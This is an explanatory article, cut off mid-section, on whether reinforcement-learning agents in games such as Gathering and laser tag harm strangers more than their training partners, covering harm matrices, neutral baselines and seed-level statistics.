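# Whether Trained Agents Harm Strangers More Than Their Training Partners

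## What are training partners, strangers and harm in multi-agent reinforcement learning?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several computer programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Researchers have used the method to train players of team games such as Capture the Flag and to build small models of social conflict. Agents usually learn alongside particular partners but may later be used with strangers, such as agents from another training run, programs from another firm, or people. It is an open question whether trained agents attack, exploit or punish these strangers more than their training partners and, if so, why.

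An agent's policy is the learned rule by which it chooses actions. It takes the agent's history of observations and actions and gives a probability for each available action. In practice, a neural network computes these probabilities. An episode is one playthrough of the game, and the return is the total reward an agent collects in an episode. Training adjusts the network over many episodes to increase the expected return. A training run is one complete training of a group of agents from one random starting point, which is set by a number called the seed. Two runs with identical code but different seeds start with different random networks and go through different chance events, so the agents can end up behaving differently.

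### A game with apples and a beam

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduces a game named Gathering that gives a clear example of an attack. Two players move about a small grid on which apples grow. An apple is worth 1 point to the player who picks it up, and it grows back after a set number of time steps. On each step, a player can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits from the beam "tag" the other player, who then disappears from the game for a set time. Tagging neither earns the shooter points nor takes any from the target. An attacker gives up a few steps of picking apples to aim and fire, then has the apples to itself until the rival comes back.

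Nobody programs the agents to do this. Each agent keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the future reward it can expect if it takes action a after seeing o, and corrects the estimate from experience:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, o′ is what the agent sees next, the maximum is over the actions a′ it could then take, α sets the size of the correction, and γ discounts later rewards. With γ at 0.99, the default in Gathering, an apple 25 steps away counts for about 0.78 of an apple now. Firing earns no immediate reward, but a successful tag leaves the agent with no rival nearby and so leads to more apples, and repeated corrections carry that value back to the shots that led to the tag. Consistent with this, Leibo and colleagues found that agents that discounted later rewards less learned to attack more readily.

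In the game Gathering, researchers trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps (40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps) and recorded how often each agent fired, as a share of the time both players were present. Agents learned highly aggressive policies when apples were scarce or when a tag removed the rival for a long time, and less aggressive ones when apples were plentiful. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) still uses a version of the game, in which two hits remove a rival for 25 steps, and notes that aggression wastes time and lowers the players' total welfare.

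### Three kinds of partner

A training partner is an agent whose policy comes from the same training run. In Gathering, it is a second network that learned alongside the first. In strict self-play, one agent controls both players during training, so the training partner is a copy of the agent.

A stranger is any co-player the agent did not meet in training. The mildest kind is an agent from another training run with the same game, rewards and learning method. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) compares such strangers with training partners by repeating one experiment several times, changing only the random seed. The results form a square table in which the row gives the run that supplied player 1, the column gives the run that supplied player 2, and each cell gives the pair's average return over 100 episodes. Diagonal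 cells show self-play, in which agents play with their training partners, and all other cells show cross-play, in which agents from different runs meet. If D is the mean of the diagonal cells and O is the mean of the others, then (D − O) / D is the share of reward that agents lose by playing with a stranger instead of a training partner.

Agents trained from different seeds are a convenient substitute for agents from different builders, but until recently nobody knew how good a substitute they were. For *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) wrote 22 variants of one learning algorithm, as independent programmers might have done, and trained eight seeds of each. They discarded 11 variants whose agents played poorly even in self-play and paired up the agents from the rest. The average cross-play score was 4.89 between seeds of the same variant and 4.85 between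 variants, a difference well within the margin of error. This is reassuring, but the test covered only one cooperative game and one algorithm, which is designed to stop agents from settling on arbitrary habits. It doesn't show whether the same holds for agents trained with ordinary algorithms or in games that allow attacks.

Some strangers are bots, which experimenters build or train to behave in a chosen way and use only for testing. The best-known collection is in Melting Pot, a DeepMind test suite described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021). A designer decides what a bot should do, trains it on a reward made for that purpose, and checks its behavior in 10 to 30 episodes with other bots. For Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean, the designers made a bot that cleans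 only while others are cleaning. The agents under test then join a game with such bots, often alongside some of their training partners. In Melting Pot, a test is in resident mode when the agents under test outnumber the bots, and in visitor mode when the bots are in the majority.

Agents from another seed and bots are strangers to different degrees. An agent from another seed learned under the same incentives as the agent it meets, while a bot may have learned under quite different ones. If an agent fires more at a bot than at its training partners, the cause may be the bot's unfamiliarity or something this particular bot does, such as shooting first.

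### Why a policy fits the partners it learned with

For one learner, the other players are part of the environment. If they never changed, the learner would face an ordinary single-agent problem, and reinforcement learning would move it towards a best response, the policy that earns the most reward against those players. In most training runs the other players are also learning, so the best response changes. Experience with particular players still shapes the learner's policy, and Lanctot and colleagues describe such policies as prone to overfitting, which means working well with the players from training and poorly with anyone else.

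*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which two players each choose one of ten levers and get 1 point if they choose the same one. A pair that trains together might settle on the seventh lever and score 1 every time, while another pair settles on the third. A player from one pair then scores nothing with a player from the other. Averaged over many pairs of players who trained separately, the expected score is 0.1, no better than chance. The choice of lever is a convention, one of several workable ways of playing together that helps only if the others follow it too, like driving on the left or on the right. According to *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), self-play often yields arbitrary conventions of this kind, which work only among agents that trained together.

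Something similar can happen in Gathering. In a hypothetical case, one agent learns to gather the northern apples and its partner the southern ones, so late in training the northern agent hardly ever sees a rival on its own side. Then a stranger that learned to roam the whole grid enters that side. The northern agent has had little training in whether to fire, retreat or keep picking in this situation, but its network will still produce an action.

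The behaviour an agent learns with its training partners need not be aggressive. Leibo and colleagues found that agents with a larger store of past experience to learn from attacked less, which they attributed to agents getting better at avoiding the beam as they gained experience of their rival. An agent whose partner was good at dodging may therefore have learned that firing seldom works, and may show the same restraint towards a clumsy stranger who would be easy to hit. A policy's fit to its training partners is a reason to expect different behaviour towards strangers, but whether that behaviour is worse has to be measured.

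### What counts as harm

An agent harms another when its conduct lowers the other's return or takes away time in which the other could have earned reward. Games differ in what a beam does. In HarvestPatch, an apple game in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), an agent that is hit loses only the opportunity to earn reward. The version of Cleanup, a river game, in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* has a penalty beam that takes points directly. Lanctot and colleagues use a laser tag game in which agents earn reward by tagging others.

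| Game | What a tag does to the target | What it does to the shooter |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering (version in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*) | Out for 25 steps after two hits; no points lost | No points either way |
| HarvestPatch | Out for 50 steps after one hit, then back at a random place; no points lost | No points either way; four steps before it can fire again |
| Cleanup (version in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*) | Loses 50 points and is out for 25 steps | Loses 1 point |
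| Laser tag | Moved to a starting point after two hits | Gains 1 point |

In Cleanup, a tagged agent loses as much reward as fifty apples would give it, and also loses time. In Gathering, it loses whatever apples it would have picked in 25 steps, which may be very few if apples are scarce. Tag counts can therefore be compared within a game but hardly at all between games. Shot counts measure harm even less directly, since a shot that misses harms nobody.

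An agent can also harm others without using a beam. A patch of apples in HarvestPatch never grows back once it is empty, so an agent that takes the last apple deprives everyone else of the patch's future harvest. Tagging an agent in that game temporarily reduces the number of pickers, which can relieve pressure on the apples, so the group may benefit from the target's loss.

Harm in this sense does not require intent. Leibo and colleagues classify policies as cooperative or defecting by how much they use the beam, and they point out that their simple learners have no internal variables corresponding to the motives psychologists study in people. An agent that blocks a corridor by accident lowers the other agent's return as surely as one that fires the beam.

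For Melting Pot, Leibo and colleagues suggest using the bots' average return as a secondary measure of harm to outsiders. If it falls when the trained agents join, those agents have harmed the bots. The main score counts only the return of the agents under test, so an agent can score well even by reducing the bots' return. When Leibo and colleagues computed the bots' average return, they left out games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because the effect on the bots in those games is negative by definition.

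Harm means different things in different games. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges games by how far the players' interests agree. In games of pure conflict, such as chess or two-player poker, one player's gain is the other's loss. Harming the other player is just winning, so an agent that harms strangers more than its training partners may merely be meeting weaker opponents. In games of pure common interest, such as the card game Hanabi, all players share one score, so an agent cannot lower its partner's score without lowering its own. A bad result with a stranger is therefore a failure of coordination.

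Mixed-motive games lie between these, with players whose interests partly agree and partly clash. Leibo and colleagues showed that Gathering is one by pairing peaceful and aggressive policies with each other and comparing the returns. Most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which two peaceful players do better than two aggressive ones, yet each player has a reason to be aggressive whatever the other does. One reason is greed, since an aggressive player can remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. The other is fear, since a peaceful player facing an aggressive one spends much of the game removed from it, whereas two aggressive players take turns tagging each other and each gets some time alone with the apples. Because agents in such a game can do well without attacking but may attack anyway, it is the place to look for a harm gap, which is the harm an agent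 does to strangers minus the harm it does to its training partners at equal opportunity. The results can be shown in a harm matrix, a table of who harms whom.

### Favoritism and hostility

A harm gap can arise because an agent spares its training partners or because it singles out strangers. Suppose an agent tags a neutral co-player five times an episode. If it tags its partners twice and strangers five times, it shows in-group favoritism, which means treating one's own group better than a neutral baseline. If it tags its partners five times and strangers eight times, it shows out-group hostility, which means treating outsiders worse than that baseline. The gap is three tags in both cases.

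The distinction comes from research on people. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, credits it to the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1954 that attachment to one's own group comes first and does not require hostility to others. William Graham Sumner had argued in 1906 that loyalty within the group and hatred of outsiders grew together. Brewer sides with Allport. She and Donald Campbell studied 30 ethnic groups in East Africa and found that almost all rated themselves above the others on traits such as honesty and friendliness, but the correlation between how highly a group rated itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was about zero. She also cites laboratory work with minimal groups, in which people favour their own group when sharing out benefits but mostly stop doing so when sharing out burdens.

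Brewer also warns that when resources are fixed, any preference for one's own group comes at the expense of outsiders, even if nobody bears them ill will. In a game with scarce apples, an agent that leaves apples for its training partner may leave fewer for a stranger, which lowers the stranger's return as an attack would. A lower return is therefore weak evidence of hostility unless it can be compared with a baseline, and a baseline is hard to find for trained agents. In an experiment with two groups of people, a person can belong to neither group, but a trained agent meets only training partners and strangers, so the experimenter has to construct the neutral case.

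There are two main explanations for why agents might harm strangers more than their training partners. The first is clashing conventions, where each agent follows habits that worked in its own training run and the mismatch causes harm. The second is disposition, where the policy itself tends to spare familiar co-players or attack unfamiliar ones. This tendency would persist even with a stranger whose habits matched the agent's own.

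## How can harm to strangers be compared with harm to training partners?

Researchers must establish that agents harm strangers more than training partners before they can ask whether clashing conventions or disposition explains the difference. Tag counts alone are not enough, because agents from different runs differ in how often they attack and how well they dodge, and a stranger may spend more time within reach.

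### The harm matrix

Harm to strangers and harm to training partners can be compared in a harm matrix, where entry H(i, j) is the harm that agents from run i do to agents from run j. Rows are attackers and columns are targets. With D training runs, the D diagonal cells hold harm to training partners, and the D(D − 1) off-diagonal cells hold harm to separately trained agents. Bots go in extra columns on the right, which have no diagonal cell because no run trained with them. H(i, j) and H(j, i) are different numbers, although they come from the same episodes. An ordinary cross-play table does not show who harms whom. Lanctot and colleagues, for example, add the two players' returns in each cell, so a low number could mean that either player suffered.

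The harm gap is then

G = (mean of the off-diagonal cells) − (mean of the diagonal cells).

The gap can be negative, as it sometimes is among people. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) gave participants from 51 countries ten units of money each and let them spend some on attacking an opponent. An attacker who outspent the defender took whatever the defender had kept. Each participant chose how much to spend against a compatriot, 25 foreigners and someone of unknown nationality. Participants spent more on attacking compatriots than on attacking the others, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

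### Attackers, targets and pairings

The invented matrix below shows hits per 100 opportunities for three training runs.

| Attacker | Target from run A | Target from run B | Target from run C | Mean toward strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 11 | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| Run B | 8 | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| Run C | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Three factors produce these numbers. Agents from run A are aggressive, and agents from run C are mild. Agents from run A are also a little harder to hit than average, and agents from run C are a little easier. Every agent also hits its own training partner 3 fewer times per 100 opportunities than it would hit an otherwise identical stranger.

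In the full matrix, harm to training partners (the diagonal) averages 7 and harm to strangers (the other cells) averages 10, a gap of 3. Every run appears equally often as attacker and as target in both averages, so general aggressiveness and general clumsiness cancel out. They cancel even in a block of two runs. For A and C, harm to strangers averages (18 + 2) / 2 = 10 and harm to partners averages (11 + 3) / 2 = 7. Testing only run A would give a gap of 17 − 11 = 6, which is too large because its partner is hard to hit. Testing only run C would give 3 − 3 = 0, which is too small because its partner is easy to hit.

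Psychologists split up such tables with the social relations model, which in this setting reads

H(i, j) = m + a(i) + b(j) + e(i, j).

Here m is the overall average, a(i) is how much more run i attacks than average, b(j) is how much more run j gets hit than average, and e(i, j) is what remains for this pairing. Only e(i, j) bears on whether agents treat strangers differently, and it may be a minor part of the variation. In a tutorial example about who seeks advice from whom at work, *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model* (2019) attributes 23% of the unexplained variation to the person on one side of the relation, 43% to the person on the other, and 34% to the pair.

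The cancellation assumes that the effects are additive. Suppose that agents from one run attack twice as often as agents from another and are also hit twice as easily. Agents from the milder run might hit their own partners at a rate of 0.05 per opportunity and agents from the aggressive run at 0.20, with a rate of 0.10 in both cross-play pairings. Same-run pairs then average 0.125 and cross-play pairs 0.10, a gap of −0.025, although no agent treats its partner differently from a stranger. Averaging the logarithms of the rates instead gives a gap of zero. Experimenters should therefore choose the scale before looking at the results, or report both.

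An average can also hide a pattern among strangers. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows this for competitive games by splitting a table of wins and losses into a rating for each player and a cyclic part, as in rock-paper-scissors, that averaging ignores. Agents from run A might attack only those from run B, B's only those from C, and C's only those from A. The harm gap would be the same as if everyone attacked all strangers at half the rate, so the matrix is worth publishing along with G.

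Bot columns need more care, because a bot that trained agents hit often may be either a stranger to them or just slow. *A Dyadic IRT Model* (2019), on the statistics of paired data, points out that to separate the effects of actors and partners, each actor must meet several partners and each partner several actors. Testing every run against several bots meets that requirement and shows which bots trained agents hit most, but not how often the bots hit one another. If the experimenter records that too, a run and a group of bots form a complete two-by-two block, and the cancellation works again.

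### Harm per opportunity

In another invented example, an agent spends 200 steps of an episode within beam range of its training partner and tags the partner 20 times, or 0.10 times per opportunity. With a stranger, the agent spends 400 steps in range and tags the stranger 32 times, or 0.08 times per opportunity. Raw harm is 60% higher with the stranger even though the rate is 20% lower, because the agent has twice as many opportunities (2 × 0.8 = 1.6).

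The stranger may spend more time in range because it wanders over the whole map, while the partner has learned to stay on its own side. The 60% still matters when deciding whether to put these agents together, because the stranger does lose more time to tags. The rate is the better first check on whether the agent singles out strangers, and here it suggests that the agent doesn't.

The rate of shots per opportunity can mislead when an agent chases strangers, because the agent creates its own opportunities and a long chase with few shots lowers the rate. Recording which agent closed the distance helps, as does starting some episodes with both already in range. Opportunities should exclude steps when the target is out of the game or the shooter's beam is recharging.

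### Shots, first strikes and lost reward

The number of tags depends on the target as well as the shooter. Suppose two hits make a tag, and an agent fires 100 shots at a partner that dodges well, landing 20 and scoring 10 tags. It then fires 60 shots at a clumsy stranger, landing 30 and scoring 15 tags. The agent attacked the stranger less but harmed it more. The matrix removes this difference as a column effect if the partner dodges everyone well, but if the partner has learned to dodge this particular shooter, only the diagonal cell falls, and the result looks like favoritism. Counting shots as well as tags reveals this problem, although some shots aren't aimed at anyone.

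Who started the fight also matters. In a test from the Melting Pot suite, one bot joins eight trained agents in a game about claiming territory. Leibo and colleagues trained the bot alongside agents given incentives to be extremely aggressive, which made the bot fairly aggressive too. They expect a group that still knows how to defend itself to do much better than one that has forgotten. Agents that can defend themselves would probably tag the bot more than they tag each other, so counting every tag as hostility to a stranger would include a lot of self-defence. An experimenter can count first strikes separately, for example shots fired after 50 steps without any shooting between the two agents.

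The social relations model also estimates the correlation between e(i, j) and e(j, i), which shows whether i tends to give j more than usual when j gives i more than usual. It was 0.64 in the advice example. *Dyadic Reciprocity as a Function of Covariates* (2020) extends the model to counts out of a total, which suits tags per opportunity, and lets this correlation depend on a property of the pair. With enough runs, a researcher could use this extension to test whether strangers retaliate against each other more than training partners do.

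Lost reward includes harms that beam counts miss, such as taking the last apple in a patch. To measure it, the target's return can be compared with what it earns alongside the same attacker with the attacker's beam switched off. The further loss when the beam is on comes from having the weapon in play. The target's return with its own training partner is a worse reference, because a target may earn less with a stranger when the two get in each other's way, even if neither fires. For groups of bots, Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring how unequally returns are spread, since an average can hide harm that falls on a few bots.

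Measuring a lack of cooperation cannot replace any of these measures of harm. In another study by Romano and colleagues, 400 people in Britain trusted compatriots with more money than foreigners, but also spent more on attacking compatriots. The correlation between how much a person invested in cooperation and in conflict was 0.02. Agents that share less with strangers may therefore not attack them more.

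### The neutral baseline

Even when measured well, the gap between harm to strangers and harm to partners doesn't show whether agents spare their partners or single out strangers. Suppose the gap is 0.05 and agents tag a neutral co-player at a rate of 0.10. The gap shows favoritism if they tag partners at 0.05 and strangers at 0.10, but hostility if they tag partners at 0.10 and strangers at 0.15.

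Experiments on people can measure the neutral rate directly. Imada, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation*, sorted 1,393 people into two groups by their taste in paintings and offered each a choice between 3,600 points and 2,700 points. Taking the larger sum left less for a future participant. Some people learned that this participant would come from their own group, some learned that the participant would come from the other group, and those in a control condition learned nothing about the participant's group. The smaller sum was chosen by 58.4% of people when the future participant was from their own group, 41.2% when the participant was from the other group, and 48.8% in the control condition. The 17-point difference between the first two conditions therefore consists of about 10 points of favoritism and 8 of what the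 researchers call derogation. Without the control condition, that difference could have been explained by favoritism alone or hostility alone.

That method works because the experimenter can withhold the label. Trained agents in a game like Gathering usually get no label, so the experimenter needs a substitute.

The overall mean of the matrix is a poor baseline for separating favoritism from hostility because its position depends on the number of runs. In the three-run example the mean is 9, which would put favoritism at 2 and hostility at 1. With D runs, this method assigns (D − 1)/D of the gap to favoritism and 1/D to hostility. With ten runs, 90% of any gap would count as favoritism, regardless of how the agents behaved.

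Agents trained with constantly changing partners are a better candidate for the baseline. They have no fixed partner to favour, so their attack rate shows roughly how much aggression the game itself produces. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes one existing method, Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a population of others saved at different stages of their learning. These agents belong in the matrix as attackers, because as targets they would be another kind of stranger. Suppose the baseline agents hit run A's agents at a rate of 0.10, and run A's agents hit each other at 0.05. Comparing these rates removes the column effect because the targets are the same.

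Training with varied partners also changes what an agent can do. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against randomly chosen fixed strategies. They learned to identify their opponent within an episode and switch to the best reply. New agents trained against these quick adapters learned to extort them. A baseline agent with these skills might attack more than a neutral one because it recognises easy victims, or less because it recognises dangerous ones. The mixture of partners also matters, since a pool full of aggressive agents teaches the baseline agent to shoot early. Lanctot and colleagues found that agents trained against mixtures of policies still lost some reward when paired with strangers in laser tag, so this kind of training does not fully remove the influence of the original partners.

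A simple bot that gathers apples and never fires has different faults. It behaves the same way in every run, which makes comparisons easy, but it never provokes the agent, and its movements may resemble nothing the agent saw in training. The rate at which an agent tags the bot also measures behaviour toward a stranger. No candidate is neutral in the way the control condition for people was, so it is safer to use two or three and check whether the results agree.

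Some baselines have a narrower purpose. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), 64 agents built on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, divide payoffs between groups. The experiment uses in-group and out-group contexts as baselines to separate bias about group labels from a general preference for fairness or efficiency. Row effects in the harm matrix similarly remove an agent's general aggressiveness, but they don't provide a neutral rate.

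### Why the training run is the unit

An experimenter can easily play thousands of episodes in each cell and estimate its result very precisely, but this does not add any training runs. If five runs produced agents that spare their partners, a million more episodes with those agents would not show whether a sixth run would do the same.

Runs differ a great deal even when only the random seed changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports an experiment that trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, and split the results into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), although they differed only in their seeds. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs so that such false positives, and missed effects, stay rare.

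The cells of a harm matrix also aren't independent, because they share runs. Ten runs give 10 diagonal cells and 90 off-diagonal ones, but each run contributes to 18 of the 90. One unusually aggressive run raises nine cells at once, and treating them as nine separate findings makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, study the same problem in international relations, where a change of leader in one country can affect its relations with every other country. In their simulations, methods that ignored the overlap grossly understated the uncertainty. Their correction was reliable with about 50 to 100 units, which here would be training runs. Few studies of trained agents have nearly that many. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) compares self-play with cross-play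 for driving agents from five seeds and reports the spread across pairings. Five seeds give 20 off-diagonal cells, and their spread doesn't show how far the average would move with five new seeds.

Wolski and colleagues avoid the overlap in their cooperative game by using each seed in only one cross-play pairing when they estimate uncertainty. The same method works for harm. Twenty runs split into ten pairs, and each pair gives a two-by-two block with its own harm gap, free of row and column effects. The ten gaps are independent, so an ordinary t-test applies. The test leaves most of the matrix unused, though the published table can still include it.

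Ten blocks may not be enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds for each of the two methods compared, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99, because halving the effect quadruples the number of seeds needed. If the harm gap averages 0.03 and varies between blocks with a standard deviation of 0.05, the usual formula gives about 22 blocks, or 44 runs, for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. Wolski and colleagues' runs each took up to nine hours on one graphics processor, so 44 runs at nine hours each would take about 400 hours.

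Outliers also matter more in small samples. Hu and colleagues report their average cross-play score both with and without the worst agent, which is sensible because one failed run can lower a whole row and column of scores. In a study of harm, if the gap disappears when one very aggressive run is left out, most runs may well produce harmless agents. But if one run in ten produces agents that attack strangers, the report should include that run because it is a result about the training method.

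## Do agents from separate training runs attack each other more?

No published experiment appears to count attacks for every pairing of training runs. The closest substitute is a set of 2017 results from a game in which agents earn points by attacking each other. Training partners scored more than strangers did, so strangers probably landed fewer attacks. Later studies add evidence about who attacks whom, though most record only scores.

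### Laser tag between strangers

Lanctot and colleagues placed two agents on a small grid map for 1,000 steps. Each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. On each step it can move, turn, wait or fire a beam that travels in a straight line with no limit on its range. Two hits tag the target, which immediately sends it to a starting point and earns the shooter 1 point. The target loses no points and little more than its position, so a tag is much milder than in Gathering, where it removes the target from the game for a time.

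The researchers trained each pair by independent learning, in which each agent treats its partner as part of the environment. They call their cross-play table a joint policy correlation matrix, and each of its cells adds the two players' returns. With D as the mean for training partners and O as the mean for strangers, the loss from playing with a stranger is

R = (D − O) / D.

On the map small2, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, so R was 10.41 / 30.44, or 0.342. The table below gives the results for all five maps, with losses calculated from the returns.

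| Game and map | Training partners (D) | Strangers (O) | Loss (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 0.342 |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 0.607 |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 0.717 |
| Gathering without tagging | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.003 |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 0.022 |

For small3, Lanctot and colleagues print a loss of 0.625, but their formula gives 0.607 from the returns they print. Either the loss or one of the returns must be a misprint, but the loss is about 60% in both cases.

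The only reward described in the rules of laser tag is the point for a tag, although neither the rules nor the appendix on the maps explicitly excludes others. If tags are the only reward, the summed return equals the number of tags in an episode. On small2, training partners tagged each other about once every 33 steps and strangers about once every 50. On small4, partners tagged each other about once every 50 steps and strangers about once every 175. By this count, strangers harmed each other less than partners did on every map.

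Strangers earned less reward than training partners did, but the reward they missed was for attacks. In a game that rewards attacking, a lower summed return can't show that agents treated each other worse.

### Shots, chances and exchanges of tags

The number of tags doesn't show how often agents fired or how often they had a chance to hit. On small4, strangers scored 28% as many tags as partners. If strangers roamed different parts of the map and had each other in the line of fire only 15% as often, they would have tagged each other nearly twice as often per opportunity (0.28 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9). A lack of opportunities is a less plausible explanation on small2, where an agent can see almost the whole map but strangers still scored a third fewer tags.

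Agents' accuracy against strangers is also unknown. An agent that fired at only one partner during training may have learned where that partner tends to step, so it could fire at a stranger just as often but miss more often.

Training partners may also have learned to trade tags in a way that benefited both. A tag gives the shooter a point and takes none from the target, so two agents that stay in the open and tag each other can both score well, and neither gains much by hiding. Lanctot and colleagues seem to interpret laser tag this way, since they label their videos of training partners as examples of coordination and their videos of strangers as examples of miscoordination. If this interpretation is right, the partners' 30 tags were more like cooperation than fighting, and strangers scored less because they had not learned the same routine.

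An ambush would produce the same total as an exchange of tags. If one agent learned where its partner reappears after a tag, it could wait there and tag the partner repeatedly. Returns of 15 and 15 would point to an exchange, and returns of 28 and 2 to an ambush, but both pairs sum to 30. Lanctot and colleagues describe a general version of their method that keeps a separate table of returns for each player. In laser tag, if tags are the only reward, player 1's table would show how often player 1 from each run tags player 2 from each run. This table would be a harm matrix, and producing it would take no extra episodes.

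Results from the two games without tagging suggest that dependence on the other player matters more than whether that player is a stranger. In gathering, agents only picked apples, and partners earned almost the same (147.34) as strangers (146.89). In pathfind, both agents score when both have reached their destinations, and strangers earned about 2% less than partners. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that it hardly matters whom an agent plays with in these games because they need no coordination. The gathering result does not show that strangers would share apples peacefully if they could attack, because agents in this version had no beam.

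In the original Gathering, which does have a beam, Leibo and colleagues paired peaceful policies with aggressive ones and compared the returns. These agents were presumably strangers, but the returns do not show whether they fired at each other more than at their training partners. The experiment does show that agents trained under different conditions can behave very differently in the same game. When training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more. A stranger trained in a harsh environment may therefore shoot more than one trained in a mild environment, no matter who the target is.

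### Training against a mixture of policies

Lanctot and colleagues also tried to make agents less dependent on one partner by training them against a range of opponents. Their method, deep cognitive hierarchies, trains policies at several levels at once. Level 0 acts at random. At each higher level, an agent practises against opponents drawn from the other player's policies at its own level and below. The method adjusts the chance of drawing each policy as results come in, but never reduces any of them to zero.

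With ten levels, the loss fell from 0.342 to 0.055 on small2 and from 0.717 to 0.150 on small4. For small3, Lanctot and colleagues report a fall from 0.625 to 0.082, but the returns they list work out to 0.607 and 0.131. On small4, five levels worked almost as well as ten, with a loss of 0.156, while three levels did worse, with a loss of 0.246.

What happened to the strangers' returns matters more for the question of harm:

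| Map | Strangers, independent learning | Strangers, mixture training | Partners, mixture training |
|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 20.03 | 26.63 | 28.20 |
| small3 | 9.06 | 23.45 | 27.00 |
| small4 | 5.71 | 15.90 | 18.72 |

If these numbers count tags, mixture training led strangers to tag each other a third more often on small2 and more than two and a half times as often on the other two maps. The agents became better at playing with strangers, which in this game means better at tagging them. Agents with narrow training had probably tagged strangers less because they handled unfamiliar opponents badly. The result suggests that wider experience can increase harm to strangers when attacks are rewarded. It doesn't suggest hostility in either group of agents, since the game gives the same reward for tagging anyone.

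Mixture training reduced what training partners earned in the other games, from 147.34 to 139.70 in gathering and from 108.73 to 90.15 in pathfind.

### Chasing an unfamiliar runner

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that agents are worse at catching a stranger, in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*. They used a game called Tag, in which two chasers pursue one runner around two obstacles for 100 steps. When either chaser touches the runner, both gain a point. The researchers trained the runners first, then fixed one runner's policy and trained pairs of chasers against it for about 30 million steps per run.

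The researchers trained 30 runs of chasers with a new method and 30 with independent PPO, a standard method in which each agent improves its own policy in small, limited steps. They then paired agents from all 60 runs in a 60-by-60 table, averaging 100 episodes per cell with no further learning. They did this once with the familiar runner and once with a runner the chasers had never encountered.

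Chasers trained with independent PPO did well with their own partners against the familiar runner. Their returns dropped sharply when they met either a new teammate or the new runner. Qu and colleagues chart these results without stating the averages, so the size of the drop is hard to compare with the losses in laser tag.

The runner is the target in this game, so the drop against the new runner means that chasers caught a stranger less often than an opponent they knew. The familiar runner was not quite a training partner, because it had stopped learning before the chasers started. The new runner might also have been harder to catch. However, chasers trained with the new method scored slightly lower than the PPO chasers against the familiar runner, and their returns hardly changed against the new one. The new runner was therefore catchable, and the PPO chasers had probably learned to catch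 one particular runner.

The new method, strategically risk-averse policy optimization, prepares each agent for partners who behave differently from its own. In a two-player game, an agent with strategy x, whose partner has strategy y, aims for a high value of

min over p of [ U(x, p) + (1/τ) · KL(p, y) ].

Here U(x, p) is the agent's expected return if its partner plays p instead of y, and KL(p, y) measures how far p departs from the partner's real strategy. The minimum is over all strategies the partner might play. In practice, an adversary takes the partner's place in training and tries to lower the agent's return, while the KL term penalises it for straying too far from what the partner would do. A larger τ weakens this penalty. Qu and colleagues set τ to 10 in Tag. As with mixture training, agents trained this way did better with strangers, which in Tag includes catching unfamiliar runners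 more often.

Chasers can't attack each other, so attacks don't explain the drop with a new teammate. Qu and colleagues attribute it partly to free-riding, in which one agent leaves the work to its partner. In their example, two players each choose whether to work. If at least one works, both gain 1, and each worker loses 0.4. A pair trained together might settle on having only one player work, for a total of 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. Suppose we pair player 1 from one run with player 2 from another, and that either player was equally likely to become the worker in each run. Half of the new pairs have one worker and get 1.6, a quarter have two workers and get 1.2, and a quarter have none and get nothing. The average is 1.1, which is 31% less than the original pairs get.

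Free-riding harms a partner who would have earned more with a hard-working teammate, so it counts as exploitation. But an agent that free-rides with strangers learned to do so with its training partner. In the example, the free-rider treats both the same way, and the difference in returns comes from whether the other player is willing to do the work.

### Attacks within a pecking order

Training partners may also attack each other regularly. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 populations of six agents to play a version of Chicken. Each episode pairs the agents at random. Each agent sees only its opponent's number and plays either hawk, the aggressive move, or dove. Two doves get nothing. If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gains 5 and the dove loses 2. Two hawks lose 10 each.

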